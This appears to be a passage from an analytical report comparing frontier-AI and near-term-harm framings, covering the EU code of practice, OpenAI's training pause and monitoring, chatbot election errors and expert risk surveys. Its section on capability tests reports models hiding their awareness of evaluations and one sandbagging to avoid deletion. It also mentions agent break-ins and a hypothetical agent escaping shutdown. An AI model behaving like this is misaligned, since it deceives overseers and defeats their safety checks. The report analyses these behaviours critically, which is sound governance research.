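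The code then names four risks that companies must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The list therefore covers all three areas in dispute, with agent risks falling mostly under loss of control.

### How fundamental rights left the EU's core list

Early drafts of the code put discrimination on the core list too. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, report that it moved to an optional list in the third draft, in March 2025, along with risks such as those to privacy and freedom of expression. Two of the three writers belonged to the group working on the code. However, Torchio and Goodgeri (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, say discrimination was demoted in the second draft.

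CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) records that the drafters considered these harms "better addressed" through other parts of the AI Act and existing laws on data protection and online platforms. They did not deny that the harms were serious. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin adds that a developer can't foresee everything other companies will do with a general-purpose model, so the companies that build the final products should answer for infringements of rights.

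CDT, a digital rights group, replied that these other laws leave gaps. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished AI systems, not to the models inside them. The EU's platform law requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model may be legally responsible for bias that it cannot inspect or remove.

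They also disagreed about what makes a risk systemic. The drafters required a link to frontier capabilities, and the AI Act's definition includes that wording. But the text also supports CDT's reading, since CDT pointed out that under the Act systemic risk also grows with a model's reach, and that the Act lists discrimination and privacy among its examples. CDT also cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. If that pattern is general, discrimination is partly a frontier risk even on the drafters' reading.

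The third draft required companies to define levels of severity for a core risk in advance, including one they would not accept, but let them decide whether to assess an optional risk at all. Seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act objected that protecting rights had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

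The final version, from July 2025, is a compromise. It keeps the four named risks but also requires companies to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and mentions non-discrimination, privacy, mental health and democratic processes as examples. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that Brando Benifei, one of the objecting members, said they had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. Torchio and Goodgeri write that the final text no longer distinguishes between systemic risks. That seems to overstate the change, because a company must always assess the four named risks but must assess discrimination only if it first decides that the risk is systemic.

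The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow this chapter. That is a reasonable number for rules about the most dangerous capabilities, but it leaves out nearly all the employers, banks and public agencies whose use of AI could discriminate.

Outside this small group, companies pay more attention to familiar harms. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, examined the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination and 15% acknowledged the risk of misalignment. The sample excludes developers that were not publicly listed, and a company that acknowledges a risk may not be managing it.

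### OpenAI slows down

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does, on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to look for more evidence that its models behaved as intended. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused any of its AI development over safety concerns.

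OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools. Detectors read the model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. In the most serious cases, if staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to stop the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

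This is a good but imperfect example of acting before harm. OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down. One was early evidence about Astra's hacking ability, and nobody had reported an attack with Astra. The other was a break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents had already carried out. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the break-in, but wrote in its own statement that it paused some work immediately afterwards.

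The break-in also showed that testing a model just before release is too late if the model can cause harm while its developer is still training or testing it. Torchio and Goodgeri had criticized the EU code for a similar reason in 2025, because it doesn't require developers to send regulators a full report on a model until they release it.

Nobody can say whether the pause prevented anything. Prevention is generally hard to measure, because an attack that never happened looks the same whether safeguards stopped it or nobody would have tried. OpenAI bore the burden of the delay and also decided how long it should last, so outsiders have to trust its judgment about when the danger has passed.

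### What capability tests miss, and what they exaggerate

A test can miss an ability because the testers did not try hard enough to draw it out. Criminals may have months to find the prompt or software that does so, while testers may have only days. OpenAI therefore treats a test result as the minimum a model can do, because it assumes users will get more out of the model later. The EU code requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. Both responses are sensible, but testers still have to guess how skilled those people are.

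Tests can also exaggerate the danger. A model may answer every question about a laboratory procedure correctly and still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience. OpenAI accepts that, on some of its tests, a low score can help rule out a dangerous ability but a high score does not prove that the model has it. The company therefore also uses expert testers and outside evaluators. A company has to judge which high scores reflect a dangerous ability, because it will withhold useful models if it accepts them all and never act if it dismisses them all.

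Models that notice the test are harder to deal with. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, though it did not necessarily behave differently in all of them. In Anthropic's own audit of the model, an AI judge concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong user cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

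Models may also recognise an evaluation without saying so, which makes reading what they write an unreliable way to check whether they have recognised it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%.

A model's awareness that it is being tested matters most for tests of what it chooses to do, because a model that behaves well under observation may not do so elsewhere. It matters less for tests of ability, since a model that breaks into a hardened network has shown that it can, whether or not it thought it was being tested. The exception is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. IAPS describes a model that worked out the right answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion.

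Bad behaviour in a test is still informative, though. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating it as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence once a model suspects it is being tested. As models get better at recognising tests, developers will find it harder to show that a model is safe than to show that it is dangerous.

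The threshold method also offers little protection against paths to harm that nobody has thought of. It starts from paths that somebody has already imagined, so better tests cannot close this gap.

### An audit, step by step

Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues' study of the US hospital program shows the near-term method at its best. They examined a program already in use and compared Black and white patients with the same risk score, using the number of chronic illnesses in each patient's records as an independent measure of need. Among patients whose scores automatically qualified them for extra care, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8.

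The researchers traced the gap to the program's reliance on spending and calculated that removing the gap would raise the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 18% to 47%. The manufacturer confirmed the problem on its own data. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

The audit identified who was harmed, by how much and why, and led directly to a repair. Nobody had to imagine a threat or agree on how many deaths would count as severe. A test of the program's abilities would probably have missed the problem, because the program was good at predicting costs.

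However, the audit came after the program had affected a great many patients. It also depended on a hospital sharing detailed records, which most companies don't have to do. The patients were unlikely to complain, because people don't usually know that a program has given them a low score. An investigator who relies on complaints will find the harms that people notice and can afford to pursue.

Saeri and colleagues argue that AI is changing too quickly for the frequency and severity of past incidents to predict future harm well. They relied instead on a survey of 272 AI risk experts, who gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if nothing changed. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85% if those 18 risks were independent, but they surely overlap. "Catastrophic" here could mean either a loss of $100 billion or a million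 deaths. Expert forecasts are available for events with no record, but the survey does not show that they are more accurate than incident records.

### Wrong answers about voting

Suppose a voter in Michigan asks a chatbot how to register for the 2026 midterm elections. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a case in which Claude gave online and postal registration deadlines that were later than the real ones. Anyone who relied on that answer could have missed the chance to register.

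The example comes from a test of seven chatbots for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 13.9% of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. More than half of the faulty answers would therefore probably have done no harm. Error rates varied more by chatbot than by question. On voting questions, Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

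Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used an interface for developers instead of the public website. The testers replied that they had compared the two and found similar results. In 2024, CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says* reported that more than half of the answers in another test were inaccurate. Meta raised a similar objection, calling those findings "meaningless" because the testers had used a model meant for developers. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* accepted that the public versions might do better or worse, but pointed out that voters may unknowingly use the developer versions in other companies' apps.

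The two tests used different questions and scoring, so their results, over half wrong and 14% wrong, cannot show how much chatbots have improved. The think tank Demos tested five AI services during Scotland's 2026 election and found factual errors in 34.1% of answers, according to Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections*. A low error rate is also not enough. States United's *AI and Elections* found that accuracy had improved, but that chatbots pointed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

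The near-term framing suits this problem well. Auditors can ask the questions voters ask, check the answers against the official rules and tell each company what to fix. Microsoft says it has already improved Copilot's election answers. Auditors can also test chatbots before anyone loses a vote. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the national data protection authority tested four chatbots and found that they steered voters to just two parties in 56% of interactions. Erikson (2026) recounts in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* that the authority warned people against using chatbots for voting advice and repeated the study for the municipal elections the following March.

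The frontier-risk framing is much less useful here. Giving a wrong registration deadline is a failure of ability, so no dangerous-capability threshold applies, and a more capable model should make fewer such mistakes. The damage is also far below any threshold set in deaths or billions of dollars. The EU code could still cover these mistakes, because it lists risks to democratic processes and a model's tendency to make things up. But a company would have to decide that wrong answers about voting were a systemic risk specific to the most advanced models, which would be hard to argue when weaker models make the same mistakes.

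### An influence campaign with the same models

Suppose that a group uses the same chatbots to keep one candidate's supporters from voting. It runs accounts that start conversations with likely supporters, win their trust and give them the wrong deadline.

In a hypothetical election, a million voters ask a chatbot about voting. If 5.9% get an answer that could mislead them, and one in ten of those relies on it and fails to vote, 5,900 people don't vote. If 52% of them would have voted for the leading candidate and 48% for the other, the accidental errors reduce the leading candidate's margin by 236 votes. A campaign that keeps the same number of people at home, all of them supporters of the leading candidate, reduces the margin by 5,900 votes, 25 times as many.

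The harm is the same for each person who lost a vote. The near-term framing captures that harm well but can miss the effect on the election result, which matters to everybody in the country. A frontier analyst would start from the campaign and ask what a model must be able to do for it to work, such as hold a believable conversation and keep track of thousands of voters. Developers could then train models to refuse requests to help with such campaigns, and could look for groups of accounts acting together.

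Even here, the frontier method's severity thresholds can exclude some harms. A stolen election that killed nobody and destroyed no property would not count as catastrophic under California's law, but the EU code and OpenAI cover election interference under harmful manipulation.

Investigators have also used older methods to handle a crude campaign of this type. In January 2024, two days before the New Hampshire primary, thousands of voters received calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Within weeks, investigators traced the calls and the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law on automated calls covered AI-generated voices. It later fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million. The law could not undo the calls, but it probably discouraged others from doing the same. A campaign run from abroad through private chats would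 be much harder to trace or punish.

Some attempts to influence voters require no access to the model. According to NPR, campaigns and political influence operations now write material specifically for chatbots to find and repeat. Digital Trends reports that a BBC journalist spent only about 20 minutes on a false blog post calling himself the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, and that within a day ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating parts of it. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) warns that hostile groups can target subjects with few reliable sources, and the rules for a small local election could easily be one.

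Neither framing fully covers this case. An audit can find the false answer but may not reveal that somebody planted it. Tests for misuse usually measure what a model will do for its user, but here the user is the victim and the attacker only runs a website. To find and stop the campaign, investigators would need to check the chatbot's answers, trace the source and test how easily false pages change those answers.

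### When the first case is one too many

Records of past harm are weak evidence about disasters that have not happened yet. If 300 deployments of a model pass without a catastrophe, the true risk could still be as high as 1% per deployment, because at that risk all 300 would pass safely about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a risk of 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 uneventful deployments. A 1% chance of an attack that kills thousands is not tolerable, though the same chance of a wrong polling address may be until an audit finds it. Premise 4 is right about risks like these, which somebody has to judge before any harm occurs.

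It is wrong about risks that give smaller warnings first. The EU code recognises near misses, events that could have become serious incidents but did not, and investigators can learn from them much as air safety investigators do. The break-in at Hugging Face was far smaller than the disasters in OpenAI's threat models, yet it led OpenAI to change how it isolates and monitors its training. Learning from small failures works only if people notice them and respond before a large one. It would fail if one new model could turn a manageable problem into a disaster within days.

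Biological weapons are therefore the clearest case for premise 4, but they are not among the three areas. Cyberattacks and agents have so far produced many smaller incidents to learn from, though a model like Astra in the hands of attackers, or an agent that its monitors could not catch, might leave little time to apply those lessons. Premise 4 is weakest for manipulation, because methods based on observed harm are well suited to gradual effects.

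## The dispute over keeping frontier risks and near-term harms apart

If the cyber, manipulation and agent risks from frontier AI are new in kind and old methods cannot manage them, they seem to need their own category and methods. This conclusion provokes more anger than the premises because a separate category would affect who gets money, staff and political attention.

Kevin Frazier takes the conclusion furthest, proposing in The Regulatory Review that the "vast preponderance" of regulatory attention and resources go to dangers that AI makes newly possible. Familiar problems such as discrimination would stay mostly under existing law. Frazier argues that broad new rules would mostly burden "boring AI", such as tutoring and scheduling software, and would hurt small companies most because they cannot afford compliance departments. Frazier also expects narrower rules to pass more easily,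 since American politicians of both parties support national security.

*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, offers a different reason for giving severe risks special attention. It argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths has the same expected toll as 1,000 certain deaths, but a regulator that acted only on documented harm would spend its whole budget on the 1,000 certain deaths. This is a good argument for watching severe risks, but it applies equally to old ones, such as nuclear war, so it does not depend on the risks being new in kind.

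Frazier's proposal does depend on novelty, and it has a practical weakness. Few patients know that a program has scored them, so a law against discrimination does little without paid investigators. Moving most of the resources away from enforcement would weaken the existing laws that are supposed to make new ones unnecessary.

### The charge of distraction

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. The paper's authors replied three days later in a statement on the website of DAIR (2023), the research institute that one of them, Timnit Gebru, had founded. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but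 objected that it steered the discussion towards imaginary "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms they saw already happening, including the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data and the concentration of power. Margaret Mitchell, another of the paper's authors, told Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

The statement also argued that talk of digital minds credits software with agency and draws attention away from the responsibility of the people who build it. That point has held up well. OpenAI's staff designed the test that led to its agents' actions against Hugging Face in July 2026, and they failed to isolate it. The statement's description of the dangers as hypothetical has held up less well, because AI-run break-ins have since happened, although human extinction remains hypothetical.

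The second part of the charge is that talk of frontier AI serves the companies that define "frontier". Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, argues that people should reject the term "frontier AI" altogether. Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) objects to the metaphor because Americans used the idea of a frontier to excuse land grabs and exploitation. The companies did help to establish the term. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and company staff helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*. Before the Bletchley summit that autumn, Jack Stilgoe, a researcher on responsible innovation, complained that the UK government had let the AI industry set the agenda. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* made a similar complaint in October 2026, warning that firms promising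 extraordinary capabilities can make themselves indispensable advisers on how to govern those capabilities.

But OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic harm from the largest models, which the governor vetoed. Their opposition is evidence against the claim that frontier rules simply serve big companies, though it doesn't rule out the narrower suspicion that companies like to discuss frontier risks as long as they can write the rules themselves.

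*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the charge that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms into causal claims and finds several of them weak. It argues that such talk may not have caused the investment boom, because ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the worry. It also argues that more investment need not draw attention away from present harms, and that companies' own statements show strong concern about any that might damage their brands. The paper accepts, however, that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract people from those harms.

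### What a survey can show about a budget

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the charge with three experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

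The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people's ratings of how much immediate harms would matter fell by 0.42 points out of 10, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for multiple tests. There was no such fall in the third and largest experiment. People in that experiment thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophic ones, whichever headlines they had read.

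This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that frightening stories make individuals care less about discrimination or fraud. It reveals much less about governments, which have to divide limited money and time between risks. If a parliamentary committee with time for 12 hearings on AI gives four of them to extinction, only eight remain for everything else, even if every member is as worried about bias as before. The experiments also measured only the immediate effect of a few headlines, whereas a political agenda forms over years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that the results don't settle questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

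Budgets and laws give mixed evidence on whether attention to frontier risks displaces work on near-term harms. In 2023 the UK government gave an initial £100 million to a taskforce on the most advanced models, which became the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That looks like displacement, but bias had also become an unpopular subject with the new American administration, and this may have influenced the decision more than warnings of catastrophe did.

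Attention to frontier risks may have helped attract money and votes for other AI problems. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, the White House announced that ten foundations had committed more than $200 million to AI work in the public interest, including the protection of rights. In autumn 2025, California's governor signed a law on catastrophic risks and a law on companion chatbots two weeks apart. But nobody knows what governments and foundations would have done without that attention, so these cases cannot show whether it helped or hurt work on other problems. Tracking budgets, hearings and staff over several years would test this better than another survey of attitudes.

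### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI behind much of the frontier framing. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. Researchers invent a method, companies build products on it, and people then adopt the products and reorganise their work around them. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so Narayanan and Kapoor expected large economic and social effects to take decades. American factories, for example, took about forty years after the first power stations to reorganise fully around electric motors.

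Narayanan and Kapoor argued that if AI is a tool people can keep control of, drastic measures against superintelligence could do more harm than good, partly by worsening ordinary problems such as inequality. They preferred resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb damage and recover. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they later stressed that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

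The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disagrees with nearly all of this. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes, among other things, that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that people could stay safe by controlling AI systems without aligning them.

Slow adoption offers little protection from attackers in the three areas, because they can switch to a better model much faster than a hospital can replace its systems. It therefore delays many of AI's benefits and lengthens the period in which attackers are ahead. Kapoor seems to accept something like this. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian report on interviews in WIRED, reports that Kapoor expects AI to give attackers a temporary advantage over the next few years because defences take time to adapt.

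The position had changed by November 2026. The 2025 essay had rejected scenarios of very rapid takeoff and called superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a research organisation called STABL, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They also call for "dramatic institutional change".

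Kapoor and colleagues still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than capability will. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They rightly plan to repeat the test as models improve, since their claim could soon go out of date.

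Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want to depend on aligning models or on keeping them from criminals. They include alignment as one of many defences and call resilience the most neglected. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, also from November 2026, shares their distrust of sweeping remedies. It argues that new risks usually resemble old ones much more than people admit, and that useful measures are more readily available.

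The range of people who can cause a harm may change within a year even if the economy takes thirty years to adapt, so none of this shows that the risks are old. The normal-technology view is a much stronger challenge to the idea that such risks need entirely separate methods than to the idea that they are new.

### Sudden catastrophe and slow collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, challenges the division between the framings more directly. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or permanent decline. Writers usually picture a decisive, abrupt catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system taking over. Kasirzadeh describes a second, accumulative path, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a trigger, perhaps a modest one, causes an irreversible collapse. These disruptions include discrimination, surveillance, false information,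 manipulation and cyberattacks, which people usually class as social or ethical risks.

An invented example shows how small harms might combine. Suppose a country can get through an emergency if at least one of three things works: engineers can restore power by hand, people believe official warnings, or banks can keep making payments. If each has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, all three fail together in one of every million emergencies. If years of relying on AI, reading false information and suffering cyberattacks then raise each chance to 10%, all three fail together in one of every thousand. Someone who examined only one of the three would find it ten times more likely to fail, and would miss the thousandfold rise in the chance of disaster. That chance would be higher still if a single cause, such as a general loss of trust, undermined all three at once.

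*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued that harms from existing AI could make other existential risks worse. False information, for instance, could make a pandemic harder to contain.

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is weakest in its claim that collapse would be "unrecoverable". Germany and Japan recovered from the Second World War within a generation, after damage far worse than anything AI has done. Kasirzadeh supports the hypothesis with an analysis of how social systems depend on one another, but gives no record of AI harms accumulating in this way and leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. The theory is also little help in deciding which harms to tackle first, because it holds that almost any harm might contribute to collapse.

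The more modest claim that small harms can add up to a severe one, without ending civilisation, is much easier to accept. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is an example. Ordinary unreliability can also cause a sudden disaster. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has warned, according to Mediafax, that using today's unreliable models to operate nuclear systems could cause catastrophic failures. A test for dangerous capabilities would miss this risk because the harm would come from a model's incompetence.

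These cases show that the distinction between the framings does not separate severe risks from mild ones. But dropping the distinction would not solve the problem of damage that builds up across many systems at once. A developer's tests cover one model and an audit usually covers one system, so neither can detect such damage.

### Four scales in place of two camps

Other researchers have tried to end the argument by describing it better. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that "near-term" and "long-term" run together four separate matters: how advanced the AI is, when people will feel its effects, how certain those effects are and how extreme they could be. Each is a scale with many positions. A rough attempt to place four risks on these scales shows how badly the two labels fit:

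| Risk | AI needed | Time of effects | Certainty | Possible severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital program that underrates Black patients' needs | Simple | Now | Measured | Grave for each patient affected |
| Break-ins run by AI agents | Frontier or a few months behind | Now | Documented, but frequency unknown | From minor to national |
| Dependence on AI companions | Already in wide use | Over years | Disputed | Unknown |
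| An agent that spreads beyond anyone's ability to switch it off | Probably beyond today's | Future | Speculative | Possibly extreme |

Break-ins by AI agents depend on frontier capabilities, but they are also a near-term risk. This may explain why cyberattacks are classified in different ways. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords listed them among near-term security risks. AI companies, however, put them at the centre of their frontier policies.

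Prunkl and Whittlestone also show how the labels lead people to misunderstand each other's arguments. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument had not assumed that it was coming soon. They disagreed instead about whether work on the problem was important and useful yet. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the division had also led researchers to neglect the long-term effects of existing AI, such as inequality that might become permanent, because the topic belonged to neither camp.

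Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, want people to assess each risk separately from the politics around it. A company may exaggerate a danger for its own benefit, but this does not show that the danger is small. They warn that unless the two sides discuss their disagreement better, society may end up managing neither short-term nor long-term risks.

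Better descriptions would prevent many pointless arguments, but they wouldn't settle how to divide a budget. Two people could agree about every entry in the table and still disagree about whether helping people who are suffering now should come first.

### How 272 experts ranked the risks

The largest attempt to compare the two sorts of risk directly is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, give the full results of the survey of 272 experts that *Unmitigated?* relied on. In three rounds between September and November 2025, the experts rated 24 risks over the following five years, first assuming that nobody took extra measures and then assuming that governments and organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. These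 were the five with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe, no extra measures | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

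The experts rated false information, one of the most familiar harms, almost as severe as weapons and cyberattacks, but gave it a much lower chance of catastrophe. They must therefore have given it a higher chance of causing serious but not catastrophic harm. This fits the idea that frontier risks stand out for their worst cases rather than for their expected harm on average.

The results with pragmatic measures fit the usual categories less well. Five risks still had a chance of catastrophe above 10%: (1) dangerous capabilities, (2) weapons and cyberattacks, (3) power centralisation, (4) environmental harm, and (5) inequality and unemployment. Saeri and colleagues point out that safeguards built into a model cannot fix problems that come from market structure and the distribution of wealth. A policy confined to dangerous capabilities would miss the last three of the five risks, which these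 experts judged among the hardest to reduce.

When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, no risk appeared on more than 27% of lists. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, followed by power centralisation and then disinformation and influence. Overreliance on AI came eighth in this vote but twentieth for severity.

There are several reasons to treat the numbers cautiously. Experts rated severity only in their own fields, so as few as 34 people rated some risks, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Domain experts also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The definition of a catastrophe included the collapse of democratic norms, which nobody knows how to compare exactly with deaths or financial losses. The results can't be used to rank the three areas against one another,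 because "dangerous capabilities" combines cyber-offence, persuasion and self-proliferation. The study also predates the attack on Hugging Face. It is useful evidence of what experts feared in late 2025, and it provides little evidence that they saw two clearly separate groups of risks.

### Shared safeguards and real conflicts

Many safeguards protect against both frontier risks and near-term harms. A bank that always rings back on a known number before making a large transfer is protected from a cloned voice, whether a teenager or a team of AI agents made the call. A hospital that can work on paper for several days can cope with ransomware, an AI agent's mistake or a bad software update. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, with no AI or attacker involved.

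In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) propose a resilience agenda for American critical infrastructure. They find that organisations in that sector are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. Frazier, who wants to keep novel threats separate, also recommends isolated backup systems for infrastructure, which would work just as well against old threats.

Independent scrutiny is another shared safeguard. *Stochastic Parrots* called for companies to document their training data and the design of their models. Kapoor (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, describes measures that both sides of that dispute could support, including transparency from developers, independent audits and keeping AI from autonomously controlling critical systems. Lawfare makes a legal case that both present and future harms call for oversight at every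 major stage, from design to changes after release.

Other measures, such as protecting a model's weights from foreign spies or compensating a patient whom a program has wrongly refused care, serve mainly one framing. The skills required also differ. A team that looks for flaws in web browsers could not easily switch to auditing hospital records, so an agency with money for only one team has to choose. Space in legal texts can be limited too, as when the EU's drafters moved fundamental rights off the code's core list.

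In a few cases, a safeguard against one sort of harm makes another worse, and more money would not remove the conflict. If a company publishes a model's weights, independent researchers can examine it for bias and a clinic can run it without sending patients' records to anyone, but criminals can remove its protections. If the company keeps the weights and monitors for misuse, it has to search conversations in which people discuss their illnesses, marriages and debts.
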